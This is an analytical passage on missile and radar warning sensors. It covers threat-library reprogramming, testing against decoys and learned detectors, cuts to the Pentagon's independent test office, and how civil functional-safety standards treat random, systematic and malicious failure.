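A radar warning receiver, the modern descendant of Boozer, shows why this is necessary. It compares each signal it receives with a library of known radars. In an invented example, the entry for a fighter's radar lists frequencies of 9.0 to 9.2 gigahertz and an interval of 400 to 450 microseconds between pulses. If the enemy shortens the interval to 300 microseconds, the signal no longer matches. Engineers can then collect the new signal and write a new entry for it. This is better than widening the old entry to cover 250 to 450 microseconds, because a friendly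 radar on the same frequencies with an interval of 350 would then set off the alarm.

The data may come from spy aircraft, ships, captured equipment or the receivers of aircraft in combat. Analysts work out what produced the signal, and engineers change the library or the software that uses it. They test the change against the new signal and the old ones, since a new entry can make the receiver mislabel a radar it used to recognise. They then send the file to units, whose crews load it into the aircraft. An update that needs no new hardware can reach a distant base quickly. In 2024, for example, the US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing reprogrammed data in Florida for B-1B bombers flying from Spain.

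The wing's work on Ukrainian F-16s that summer gives some idea of the time involved. Denmark and the Netherlands supplied the aircraft. *Dominate the spectrum*, the wing's own account, by Aronson, describes how its 68th Electronic Warfare Squadron worked with Danish and Norwegian specialists. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Americans did not know the aircraft's electronic warfare system, so they had to learn it first and rely on data from Denmark and Norway.

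In a statement quoted by Defense One (2024), the Air Force said the team was able to "figure out the system in two weeks". The team then worked with a partner, in the partner's country, to develop the mission data file, so the two weeks seem to cover only learning the system, and the whole job must have taken longer. President Zelenskyy presented the first aircraft on 4 August, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force unit works to reprogram electronic warfare system on F-16s* (2024) described the effort on 26 August.

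Ukraine then became a formal customer for the squadron's updates. Foreign customers usually send back data from training, but the Ukrainians would send data from combat. That should improve later updates, because it shows how Russian equipment behaves in war. However, the public accounts come almost entirely from the Air Force and include no figures on whether the new file protected the aircraft better than the old one.

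How much a fast update helps depends on how often the enemy changes its signals. If the enemy changes a signal every 60 days and an update arrives two weeks after each change, the library is out of date for about a quarter of the time. If noticing the change takes a further 30 days, that rises to nearly three-quarters. Cutting the programmers' time from two weeks to one would then help less than noticing the change sooner.

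Old test results therefore no longer justify confidence in a sensor once the threat changes, even if nothing on the aircraft has changed or broken. If the sensor is tested in January and the signals it faces change by December, it may perform exactly as it did in the test and still fail to protect its aircraft. The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) tells testers to plan how they will re-evaluate a system in service as the system and the threat evolve.

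Updates also depend on rights and information that the buyer has to secure early. The 2020 instruction requires contracts to provide technical data, including software algorithms, so that the military can work out what intelligence a system needs. For a learned detector, the buyer would also need the training recordings, the labels and the means to retrain the model. Engineers could then use a new recording to train the next version. But retraining may change the model's response to every other missile and decoy, so they would have to repeat many more tests than for a new library entry, which they can check almost on its own.

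### Holding something back for wartime

Reprogramming works only if someone can collect the enemy's signals, so each side tries to limit what the other can collect. One way is to keep wartime reserve modes, which are settings or procedures that a military holds back in peacetime so that an enemy cannot study them. A radar might have frequencies or pulse patterns that its operators never use in exercises. An enemy with a library of the radar's peacetime signals would then face unfamiliar ones when war began.

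As with Window, the advantage fades once the fighting starts, because the enemy can then study the new mode. A military therefore has to decide when using a secret capability is worth revealing it.

Secrecy also limits how much the owner can learn about the reserve mode. Crews can't practise with it where an enemy might listen, and engineers may have to test it in a shielded chamber instead of on a range. If it works in all of 20 independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about 14 per cent of the time under the conditions they tried. More trials would give a tighter estimate but could increase the risk of exposure.

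A decoy that the enemy holds back for wartime also leaves a gap in a learned detector's training data, and more peacetime recordings would not fill it. Designers can simulate what the enemy might be holding back, but the detector then depends partly on guesses about the enemy.

### What Belenko and Tolkachev gave away

On 6 September 1976 Viktor Belenko, a Soviet pilot, flew his MiG-25 interceptor to Hakodate in Japan. Japanese and American specialists took it apart before Japan returned it to the Soviet Union. In the usual account, they found the aircraft heavier and less agile than Western analysts had feared. Its radar used vacuum tubes and was powerful enough to burn through much jamming, but poor at picking out low-flying aircraft against the ground.

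An enemy that captures a radar can learn how much jamming it tolerates and on which frequencies. In the earlier example, if this knowledge let the enemy narrow its jamming noise from 100 to 10 times the receiver's bandwidth, the burn-through range would fall from 11 km to about 3.5 km.

The Soviet Union responded to the defection with a new version, the MiG-25PD, whose radar could track aircraft flying below it, and later refitted many of the older interceptors. It reportedly also changed the system its aircraft used to identify each other. The defection made this modernisation urgent, though some of it might have come anyway, because the original radar was weak at low altitude whether or not the Americans knew it.

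Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, secretly passed documents to the CIA. Royden (2003), a former CIA officer, drew on the agency's operational files for his study *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky*. By his account, Tolkachev supplied a huge volume of intelligence on Soviet military research and development for over seven years. The documents are generally thought to have covered the radars of several fighters, including the MiG-29 and MiG-31, so American designers could learn about some of these radars before encountering the aircraft in service.

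Keeler's *Verifying Tolkachev* credits the information with redirecting American defence spending and saving the United States more than a billion dollars. How much the Soviet Union had to spend to repair the damage is harder to establish. According to many accounts, it developed a modified radar for the MiG-29 partly because Tolkachev had compromised the original, but the original had other shortcomings, so the redesign can't be attributed entirely to him.

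The KGB arrested Tolkachev on 9 June 1985, and the Soviet news agency announced his execution in September 1986, according to the CIA's *Adolf Tolkachev* (2008). The Soviet Union knew about Belenko's flight at once and could start replacing what it had lost. But while Tolkachev's spying went undetected, Soviet designers relied for years on the secrecy of information that American engineers were already reading.

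### When to assume the enemy knows the design

Cryptographers have a rule for this problem from the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy obtains it. Its security should depend only on keeping the key secret, and the key is a short piece of information that users can easily change. The rule doesn't require publishing the design, but many cryptographers do so because outsiders often find faults that the inventors missed.

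Parts of a sensor can follow the same rule. Suppose a frequency-agile radar generates its sequence of frequencies from a key that the crew changes before each mission. An enemy who captures the radar then learns how it makes sequences but not which one comes next. In ElAyadi and Ibrahim's calculation, the ten-frequency radar with a fixed sequence scored only 1.15 against a jammer that had recorded the sequence. With a new key for each mission, the jammer has to follow each frequency change as it happens, and the score returns to 1.9.

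That is a useful improvement but a small one by a cryptographer's standards. A modern cipher key may have 128 binary digits, which gives about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, far too many to try. The radar has only ten frequencies, and an enemy with enough power can jam all ten without knowing the key. A key also can hide only the choices that the designer is free to change, and the physics of the target isn't one of them. However secret its software, a missile warner must react to a hot, approaching rocket motor, so an enemy who can reproduce that signal doesn't need the software.

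The Kerckhoffs rule makes most sense for equipment that an enemy will probably obtain. Aircraft crash, allies buy the same missiles, and one captured warner may reveal how thousands of others work. The Defense Acquisition University's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment* advises programmes to start from the highest level of exposure, the level for exported equipment. Programmes also plan protections that can delay an enemy trying to reverse-engineer captured hardware.

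Secrecy is more reasonable when the owner controls every copy, as with the software in a warning satellite's ground station, or when a known weakness will take years to repair. It also suits a trick that needs to work only once. But a design that depends on secrecy needs a plan that someone can carry out quickly when the secret gets out.

Suppose a warner misses 2 per cent of attacks by an enemy who doesn't know its design and 40 per cent by one who does. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the enemy knows, the average miss rate is 5.8 per cent, which may look acceptable but matches neither case. A crew facing an informed enemy has a warner that misses 40 per cent of attacks, and its makers may not learn of the leak for years, as the Soviet designers found. A buyer would do better to judge the design on the 40 per cent and treat any benefit from secrecy as a bonus.

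The millions of numbers that define a learned detector's rule make a poor secret key, because every aircraft that carries the detector carries a copy of them, and replacing them means training and testing the model again. An enemy with a copy could test decoys against the detector in private, as often as needed, before using one in combat.

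## How resistance to countermeasures is tested

Developers can test a missile-warning detector against decoys before an enemy does, if their decoys are enough like the enemy's and someone on their own side will try hard to defeat the detector. Engineers usually start with a computer model and work up to flight tests against people who are trying to defeat the system. More realistic tests cost more, so the most realistic ones have the fewest trials.

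### Computer models and laboratory tests

A computer simulation models the missile's flame, the air that absorbs part of its radiation, the background, the decoys and often the sensor. Simulating a flare costs almost nothing, so engineers can test far more flares than they could burn. Suppose five properties of a flare matter, such as its burn time and how fast it falls, and engineers want to try ten values of each. Testing every combination would take 100,000 flares. A computer that simulated one a second would finish in 28 hours, while a test range that burned ten a day would need 27 years. Simulation is also the only practical way to study some events, such as a mass attack by long-range missiles.

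A simulation contains only what its programmers put in. If every flare in the model lights up quickly, no number of runs will show that a seeker is fooled by slower ones, which is one possible explanation for the AIM-9P's failure. Learned detectors add another risk when the same program generates both the training and test examples. The detector may learn a quirk of the program, such as flames with overly sharp edges, and score almost perfectly because the test examples share it.

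Modellers therefore need measurements of real missiles. In fiscal 2016, American teams recorded five types of threat rocket motor burning on the ground in Finland, according to that year's annual report from the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Such recordings capture the flame's spectrum and how its brightness changes, but the flame looks different when a missile is flying fast through thin air.

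Engineers can also put the actual sensor in a laboratory and feed it artificial signals, a method called hardware-in-the-loop testing. A projector shows an infrared seeker a moving scene, or a generator sends a radar false echoes, and a computer changes the signal in response to what the sensor does. If the seeker turns towards a flare, the scene shifts as it would in flight. Engineers can change one line of software and repeat the same engagement. They also test the real electronics, including delays and limits that a simulation may leave out. A simplified model of a seeker could easily omit a fault like the overloaded stage that made the Redeye missiles miss so widely.

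The artificial scene has its own limits. If a projector shows 100 pictures a second and a warning sensor takes 1,000 readings a second, the sensor records the same picture ten times and then a sudden jump. A detector that recognises a motor by its rapid flicker might then fail only because the projector is too slow. Vibration, dirt on the sensor's window and sunlight glinting off the aircraft's skin are also missing unless someone adds them. In February 2016 the Pentagon's Center for Countermeasures tested a new set of measuring instruments outdoors in Alabama and found faults that, according to DOT&E, a laboratory could not have revealed.

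### Ranges, captured equipment and a live opponent

On an open-air range, the sensor flies on its own aircraft while testers on the ground imitate the threat. They may transmit the pulses of an enemy radar or shine a lamp that brightens like an approaching missile. The trial includes real weather, backgrounds and crew, but its value depends on how accurate the imitation is. Testers therefore want threat-representative equipment, which is close enough to the enemy's for the results to carry over.

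A lamp can imitate a missile's rise in brightness better than its motion. Ignoring absorption by the air, a missile that closes from 3 km to 1 km becomes nine times as bright. At 500 metres a second this takes four seconds, and a lamp can brighten at the same rate. But a lamp on the ground does not fly at the aircraft, so its bearing drifts backwards as a helicopter passes, just as a fire's would. A warner that checks the bearing may rightly reject it. The drift almost disappears if the helicopter hovers or flies straight at the lamp, but then the trial covers only those cases.

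A trial succeeds when the warner reports the lamp as a missile, but that report is also a false alarm. An enemy with similar equipment could presumably cause the same false alarms to make crews waste their flares, at least from positions where the lamp's lack of movement does not give it away. This may cost less than firing a rocket at the aircraft.

Captured or purchased equipment avoids the mismatch Manclark complained of in simulators, because it has features nobody knew to copy, such as the Atoll's faster-turning seeker. But testers rarely have much of it, and what they have may be old, worn or a version made for export. If a fifth of an enemy's flares came from a factory that used a different mixture, a sample of five captured flares would include none from that factory about one time in three. Owners are also reluctant to fire a missile they can't replace, so they may carry its seeker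 under an aircraft instead, as in the Atoll flights. In such a test, the seeker never closes in on its target.

All these tests follow a plan, but an opposing team that is free to improvise can watch how the sensor and its crew react and then try something else. It might jam a radar first and release a decoy while the crew is busy, a combination the designers may never have considered. At the Red Flag exercises in Nevada in 2016, the Center for Countermeasures simulated attacks with shoulder-launched missiles and observed the aircraft's equipment and the crews' responses. These were mainly training events, but they covered whether people act on a warning, which a laboratory test leaves out.

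Free play gives poor statistics because an exercise may contain only 20 engagements, no two of them alike. A team that beats the sensor has shown that a weakness exists, but not how often the sensor will fail. The sensor may still be vulnerable if the team fails to beat it, since the team may have had only two weeks and a real enemy has years. Safety rules also stop the team from firing live missiles at crews, and secrecy may keep the team's best tricks out of the exercise. A team from the same air force may share the designers' blind spots.

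Engineers can use each kind of test to check the cheaper ones. Suppose a simulation predicts that a warner will detect 95 per cent of missiles, but on the range it detects only 12 of 20. If the prediction were right, a result that bad would happen about three times in a million, so either the simulation or the range's imitation of a missile is wrong. A result of 19 out of 20 would support using the simulation for conditions close to those on the range, but would provide little evidence about how the warner would handle a decoy that neither test included.

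### The Center for Countermeasures in 2016

The Center for Countermeasures tests countermeasures and the means of resisting them for DOT&E, the armed services and weapons developers. In fiscal 2016 it completed 32 activities and analysed more than 30 systems or parts of systems, with special attention to protecting helicopters. About 40 per cent of its work was on protective equipment for aircraft, mostly in response to urgent requests from the forces. Another 26 per cent went into improving its test equipment and methods.

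Many of the tests involved the Advanced Threat Warner, an infrared missile approach warner paired with a jammer that aims a laser beam at the missile. In one test, the testers set up the system on a tower and checked whether it could keep tracking a simulated missile with flares in view. In another, they put competing sources in front of it and measured whether the laser still hit the right one. They also hid a missile simulator among Houston's buildings and industry and flew an Apache helicopter around the city to see whether the warner could pick out the simulator.

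For the missile-warning sensors, the report describes what the Center measured and who used the data, but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The clearest public findings are about flares. The Center pointed eight infrared seekers at helicopters that were releasing flares, analysed the results almost immediately and suggested changes to the flares' timing or pattern during the test. After one series of tests on five helicopter configurations, the Army changed the flare sequences already in service on all but the CH-47F Chinook. A similar series led Army special operations aviators to buy new flares for two other helicopters.

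Tests with real seekers showed that flare sequences crews already relied on could be improved. An enemy with a captured missile warner could use the same method equally well, and a test with one fixed set of decoys does not reproduce an opponent who adjusts them between attempts.

### What two manuals require

On 9 December 2024 DOT&E issued two Department of Defense manuals that make much of this practice policy. The manual on survivability testing, DoDM 5000.99, requires realistic tests against live threats, including jamming, directed-energy weapons and threats that use AI. Testers must use the latest intelligence and cover the threats that matter over the system's expected life. They must also test with trained operators, because a sensor that works for its designers may fail when a tired crew uses it.

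The manual calls for both cooperative tests, in which the testers work with the people who run the system and can stop to examine a weakness, and adversarial tests, in which they act as the enemy. Programmes have to repeat cooperative tests for successive purchasing decisions, but only some procurement routes require them to repeat adversarial tests. On the other routes, a retrained detector could reach the next decision without another adversarial test. It would still go through regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that used to work.

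The companion manual, DoDM 5000.101, covers systems that use AI (Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024)). It focuses mainly on models trained on labelled examples (supervised learning), so it applies to a learned missile warner. It excludes reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and generative AI, which produces text or images, until test procedures for them mature.

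Every programme under the manual must have a data plan that separates four sets. Developers fit the model to a training set, adjust it with a validation set, and share a test set with the testers. The testers also keep an independent test set that the developers never see and that shares no examples with the other three. It must include new kinds of examples as well as familiar ones.

Testers withhold the test recordings because developers who use them to choose a detector can underestimate how often it misses. Suppose developers build 20 versions of a detector, each with a true miss rate of 10 per cent, and try them all on the same 100 missile recordings. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best version will typically miss only about 5 missiles, by luck alone. The developers then choose that version and report a miss rate of 5 per cent, but it will miss about 10 per cent on recordings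 that weren't used to choose it.

Withholding the independent set prevents developers from fitting the detector to the test, whether by accident or on purpose. But it does not simulate an enemy who studies the detector and then chooses inputs. A new kind of example does not have to be hostile, since unfamiliar weather or terrain would also count. The manual also allows synthetic data in the set, so a detector that has learned a simulator's quirks could still pass.

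The wording is looser on deliberate attack. Testing "may include" evaluating the model in the presence of adversarial attacks and enlarging the independent test set over time. An earlier paragraph requires testing to involve scientific methods of measuring performance, but it mentions robustness to adversarial inputs (inputs altered on purpose to make the model err) only as an example of what those methods might measure. Testers must evaluate how the model works with the crew and the rest of the system, and the possible consequences of its errors and vulnerabilities.

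A programme office short of time could read this as permission to skip testing attacks on the model itself. Testers would still have to consider flares and jamming, because the survivability manual would apply to the whole sensor. But they might use the same flares for every version of the detector and never look for the ones that each version handles worst.

### Who chooses the threat

Whoever picks the decoys can make any of these tests easy. The office buying a sensor wants it to succeed and has a schedule to keep, so Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to evaluate the tests separately. The U.S. Code's *Title 10 Armed Forces* makes the director and staff independent of every official responsible for acquisition. The armed services still have their own test teams. DOT&E can't stop a programme that does badly, so its influence comes from its access to the tests and its reports.

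In May 2025 Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on 30 June 2026 that authorised civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 30 and later recovered to 45, according to Military Times (2026). The breakdown by department in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to only 89 posts before the cut, close to the 82 civilians on staff reported in Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. If the office then filled all 30 remaining posts, it lost about 50 people, which is fewer than the 96 authorised posts cut but still well over half its civilian staff.

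The recovery in posts was uneven. Air warfare, which would naturally cover missile approach warners, fell from 14 posts to 4 and had recovered only to 6 by January 2026. Space and strategic warfare fell from 14 to 3, then rose to 9.

The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of the drop came from programmes that had finished testing, merged or ended, rather than from the cuts. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes outside their expertise, and named electronic warfare as one of the gaps. An officer who doesn't know how a repeater pulls a radar off its target is poorly placed to object when a test plan leaves that technique out.

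The staff also lost access to threat and test information. A letter to Hegseth from Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), quotes GAO's finding that the staff went without a central store of test data for about two months. Hegseth's order had ended the support of the contractor that managed the store. GAO also found that the staff had too few secure rooms for classified work. The details of enemy jammers and flares are mostly secret, so a tester without such a room can't easily compare the threat in a test plan with the real one.

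Hegseth said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Officials who spoke to CNN disputed that the office was redundant, since no other body independently audits equipment across all the services. In a speech that November about wider procurement reform, Hegseth argued for speed more generally: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

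There is a real argument for speed, because crews fly with a worse warner while they wait for a better one. But the Center for Countermeasures did much of its work in 2016 for urgent requests, so speed does not rule out testing against a realistic threat. The faster procurement routes are more worrying. By February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of them, the middle tier of acquisition, and its staff feared that the services were using such routes to avoid operational tests.

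GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", though it acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. It did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have caught. But a year is a short time to find such a fault, and a weakness to deception may not show until an enemy exploits it.

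### The withdrawal of the public reports

On 30 July 2026 DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports, including the kind that described the Center's work. Readers now need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check. The Pentagon called the move a proactive security measure and said adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points into highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026).

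Critics replied that the law does not allow this. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, cites one statute that requires an unclassified annual report and another that requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress online. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports, and Warren said that hiding malfunctions could get service members killed. POGO also found that on 17 August many of the files were still on the Pentagon's website for anyone who knew the address, and it published copies of them.

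The office had removed its reports from the web once before, after the attacks of September 2001, although the public could still get printed copies. Tom Christie, its director at the time, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking had been "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He later favoured putting the reports back online, and noted that the law already allowed a classified version for anything too sensitive to publish.

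The Pentagon's concern is partly justified. The 2016 report alone names the aircraft that carried each warner and reveals that the Army had found reason to change the flares on four helicopters. Someone using software to combine such details from 25 years of reports could probably learn something useful. But any serious adversary has had years to copy the old reports, so restricting them now mainly affects people who had no reason to save them.

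Withholding future reports would deny an enemy new information, but it would also remove one of the few checks open to outsiders. The public could learn from earlier reports whether an independent office had examined a missile-warning system, what kind of threat the testers had used and which shortfalls the office was willing to name. It never had the system's detection rates and could not have expected them. Without the reports, people outside the government have to rely on the word of the department buying the system.

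## What civil functional-safety standards assume about failure

A chemical plant's insurer and safety regulator also have to decide whether to trust an emergency shutdown system they did not build, and they want better grounds than the maker's word. In civil industry those grounds usually come from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for functional safety. Process plants, railways and cars have their own versions.

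### From hazard to target

Engineers who follow the standard first list the hazards, meaning anything that could cause harm. For each hazard, they estimate how bad the harm could be and how often it would occur. If the risk is higher than people will accept, they redesign the plant or add a safety function, such as an automatic shutdown.

Suppose a reactor overheats about once a year and would explode if nothing stopped it. If the tolerable rate is one explosion in 5,000 years, the shutdown system may fail on at most one overheating in 5,000. The target failure probability is the tolerable rate of accidents divided by the rate of demands on the system, here 0.0002.

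IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels. The level depends on the chance that a function fails when needed if it has to act once a year or less, and on its rate of dangerous failures per hour if it acts more often or runs continuously. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, reproduces the standard's limits in a handbook. The last column below converts the hourly rates into years.

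| Integrity level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

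The reactor's shutdown system needs safety integrity level 3. A missile approach warner would need one target for the probability of missing a missile when one comes, and another for the hourly rate of false alarms, since these can happen at any time.

### Random and systematic failure

A random failure happens when hardware wears out or breaks by chance. Suppose the reactor's shutdown valve seizes once in 500 years on average, and staff test it every year. A seized valve would go unnoticed for about six months on average, so the chance that it is out of action at any given moment is 1/500 × 1/2, or one in a thousand. That is five times the target of one in 5,000. The engineers can test the valve five times as often or fit a second one.

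If two such valves fail independently, the chance that both are out of action is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or about one in a million. But a bad batch of steel or a careless mechanic can disable both. If *β* is the share of failures that hit both valves together, the chance becomes

*β* × 10⁻³ + [(1 − *β*) × 10⁻³]²

With a tenth of failures shared, this comes to about 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times worse than the independent figure but still good enough for the reactor. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), a training workshop, covers this effect of shared causes and imperfect testing. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook 2010 Edition* (2010) has a more detailed model for systems with several channels.

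A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design or software, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. If a programmer typed 510 degrees instead of 150 as the shutdown temperature, the system would fail to shut down whenever the temperature passed 150 but stayed below 510. Neither testing the valves more often nor adding a second computer running the same program would help.

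The failure rate often used to describe a level 3 system, less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, covers only random hardware failures. IEC 61508 deals with systematic faults through rigour of process. Higher levels call for more demanding methods of specification, review and testing, and for assessors who are more independent of the developers. The *SIL Methodology Brochure* from ABB, an engineering company, therefore lists the failure rate as only one of three things to check, along with the arrangement of redundant hardware and the "systematic capability" of each device, which reflects the care taken in its development.

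Testing alone could hardly supply the missing failure rate for software. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a program fails less than once in 100 million hours, testers would have to run it for about 300 million hours without a failure, which would take 34,000 years with a single copy.

### The aviation version

Aviation applies the same logic. Under ARP4754B, SAE International's guideline for developing aircraft systems, engineers assess how the failure of each function would affect the aircraft. For a large airliner, regulators expect any failure that would destroy the aircraft to have a probability below about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

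DO-178C covers the software. According to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), developers assign each piece of software a design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where its effects would be minor. The level determines how much work they must do to prevent and find errors, but it does not give the software a failure rate.

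At level A, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, the rule "sound the alarm if the source is brightening and its bearing is steady" needs three tests, one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. Developers must also be able to trace every piece of code to a requirement.

These checks are much less informative for a learned detector. The code of a neural network mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, so a handful of images may exercise every line of it. The detector's rule is in the numbers, and no engineer can point to the ones that check for a steady bearing. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on a draft aviation standard for machine learning, describes this as a gap in current certification. (EUROCAE is the European body that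 writes standards for aviation equipment.)

### Why a learned detector's errors are systematic

A learned detector's settings normally stay fixed after training, so the same recording produces the same score each time. If the detector misses a missile against a certain background, it will miss an identical missile against that background again. The draft standard therefore treats a deployed model as software, which is either correct or incorrect, and considers random failure only in the hardware it runs on.

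The distinction is easy to overlook because developers report a learned detector's performance as a rate. Suppose a missile warner misses 1 per cent of missiles in ordinary scenes and 60 per cent when a certain flare burns nearby. If the flare appears in one test recording in a hundred, the overall miss rate is 1.6 per cent. This figure is an average over the scenes the testers happened to choose, even though it looks like a valve's failure rate. An enemy who lights the flare with every missile raises the miss rate to 60 per cent without changing anything inside the warner.

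The slides also describe safety in machine learning as performance at chosen thresholds. That is reasonable if each kind of scene is about as common in testing as in service. An airport camera that looks for birds might come close to meeting that condition, since birds do not try to deceive it.

### Why a failure rate does not cover an enemy

*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a book chapter on the general standard and its version for process plants, lists three ways a malicious intruder can undermine a safety analysis: creating a hazard, making an existing hazard more frequent, or stopping a safety function from working.

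An attacker can do a lot of damage just by making a hazard more frequent. In the chapter's example, engineers expect a reactor to overheat once a year, but an intruder makes it overheat daily. If the shutdown system has an independent 1-in-5,000 chance of failing each time, the expected time to an explosion drops from 5,000 years to about 14, even though the system is as reliable as its makers claimed.

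A false-alarm rate has the same weakness. Suppose a strategic warning system raises false alarms at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one in about 11,400 years. Over a 30-day crisis, the chance of a false alarm is about 7 in a million. If an enemy tries once during that crisis to fake an attack, with a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance of a false alarm rises to about one in ten, roughly 14,000 times higher. This can happen without any component failing, so the 10⁻⁸ figure can be accurate and still leave out nearly all the risk.

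A longer average would not help much. With one such crisis every 20 years, deception would cause a false alarm about once in 200 years. But the enemy would time those alarms for moments when commanders already expected an attack and had the least time to check.

Redundancy also protects less against deception than against breakdown. If two channels each fail with probability 10⁻³, the probability that both fail is about 10⁻⁶ when their failures are independent and 10⁻⁴ when a tenth are shared. If one trick defeats both, it rises to 10⁻³, the same as for one channel. Even 10⁻³ is too low once the enemy uses the trick, because the probability that both channels fail is then the probability that the trick works. Dual phenomenology helps because few tricks work on both of its channels.

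The same calculation can include deception, with 0.1 as one more probability, but nobody has a record of attempts to deceive a strategic warning system from which to estimate that figure. Valve makers, by contrast, can count the thousands of valves that have seized. Any figure for deception would also change as soon as the enemy found a better trick or obtained the design.

### Measuring attacks by effort

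In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) looked for a measure of security comparable to hardware failure rates. They argued that time is usually the wrong scale for deliberate attacks. A system can run indefinitely without a breach if nobody attacks it, and an attacker can practise for months on another copy, unseen by the owner, then spend only minutes on the real one. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead, including money, time, skill and experience.

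If *E* is the effort an attacker needs to achieve the next breach, the probability that the system survives an effort *e* is

R(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*)

In the simplest case, each extra unit of effort has the same chance of success. If the average effort needed is *m*, the probability R(*e*) that the warner withstands effort *e* is exp(−*e*/*m*). Suppose a team needs ten weeks on average to find a decoy that beats a particular missile warner. The warner would then have an 82 per cent chance of withstanding two weeks of effort, but only a 5 per cent chance of withstanding 30 weeks. A buyer could use these figures to judge how hard the warner is to beat without having to guess whether the enemy will try.

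Littlewood and his co-authors doubted that real attacks would follow such a simple curve. Attackers usually try their most promising ideas first, so their chance of success should fall as they go on. But they also learn from failure, which raises their chance. For example, if a system has 1,000 equally likely passwords and an attacker never repeats a guess, the first guess has a 1-in-1,000 chance and the guess after 900 failures has a 1-in-100 chance. The researchers did not know whether the two effects cancel out.

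The simple curve also treats ten teams working for a week each as equal to one team working for ten weeks, an assumption the paper questioned. It describes only the first use of a weakness, since later attacks that exploit it may take almost no effort. For example, a flare that beats one missile warner would probably beat every copy of it.

They saw a deeper problem in the attacker's ability to invent new methods. A reliability engineer can assume, at least in principle, a fixed set of possible inputs that arrive in stable proportions. An attacker drops methods that fail and thinks of others, so the proportions keep changing and the set may grow. They did not consider this decisive, however, because nature also produces inputs that nobody anticipated, and the surprise looks much the same to the owner.

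The proposal led to some small experiments. One suggestion was to let "tame" attackers loose on a real system and record what they did, and *On measurement of operational security* (Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues) describes a pilot to see whether such data could be collected. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) reports two further experiments on how to measure an attacker's effort and reward.

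The 1993 paper had already acknowledged that its work was far from a theory that could quantify a particular system's security. It advised researchers to begin with systems of modest security, where breaches are common enough to count, so a warning system for nuclear attack would be about the hardest place to start. Attempts to demonstrate extremely high reliability in software had been "notably unsuccessful", and demonstrating very high security seemed to be a similar problem.

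No measure of the effort needed to breach a system has since become a standard requirement the way failure rates have. A rougher version of the idea is in everyday use in IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems. These standards grade protection by the skill and resources of the attacker it should withstand, but do not assign probabilities to the grades.

### What the standards require about malice

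The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, as quoted in the chapter on cybersecurity, requires engineers to determine hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find a foreseeable security threat, the standard only recommends that they analyse it and then look for vulnerabilities, using "should" rather than "shall", the word that marks a requirement.

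An enemy who releases decoys near a missile warner is foreseeable, so on a plain reading the clause covers deception. This supports the safety engineer who blames the specification when foil or flares defeat a sensor. But for the analysis, the standard refers engineers to IEC 62443, which is mainly about protecting networks, software and access to equipment. An enemy can deceive a missile warner through its lens without touching any of these, so a warner with strong passwords and encrypted connections could still follow the wrong source of heat.

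IEC 61511, the version for process plants, is stricter. It requires a security risk assessment and a design that can withstand the risks found. Its detailed provisions again deal with access, such as restricting who can change a program or override a sensor. The chapter concludes that neither standard would eliminate even well-known weaknesses, such as unchanged default passwords.

Safety and security standards are usually applied side by side. CENELEC and IEC's technical report *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020) gives guidance on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together, treating unintentional risks as a safety matter and intentional threats as a security matter. For example, a safety specification from the OPC Foundation, which develops standards for industrial communication, covers only functional safety and tells users to carry out a separate threat analysis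 under IEC 62443. Its compliance tests leave out security on the assumption that the underlying mechanisms are already adequate.

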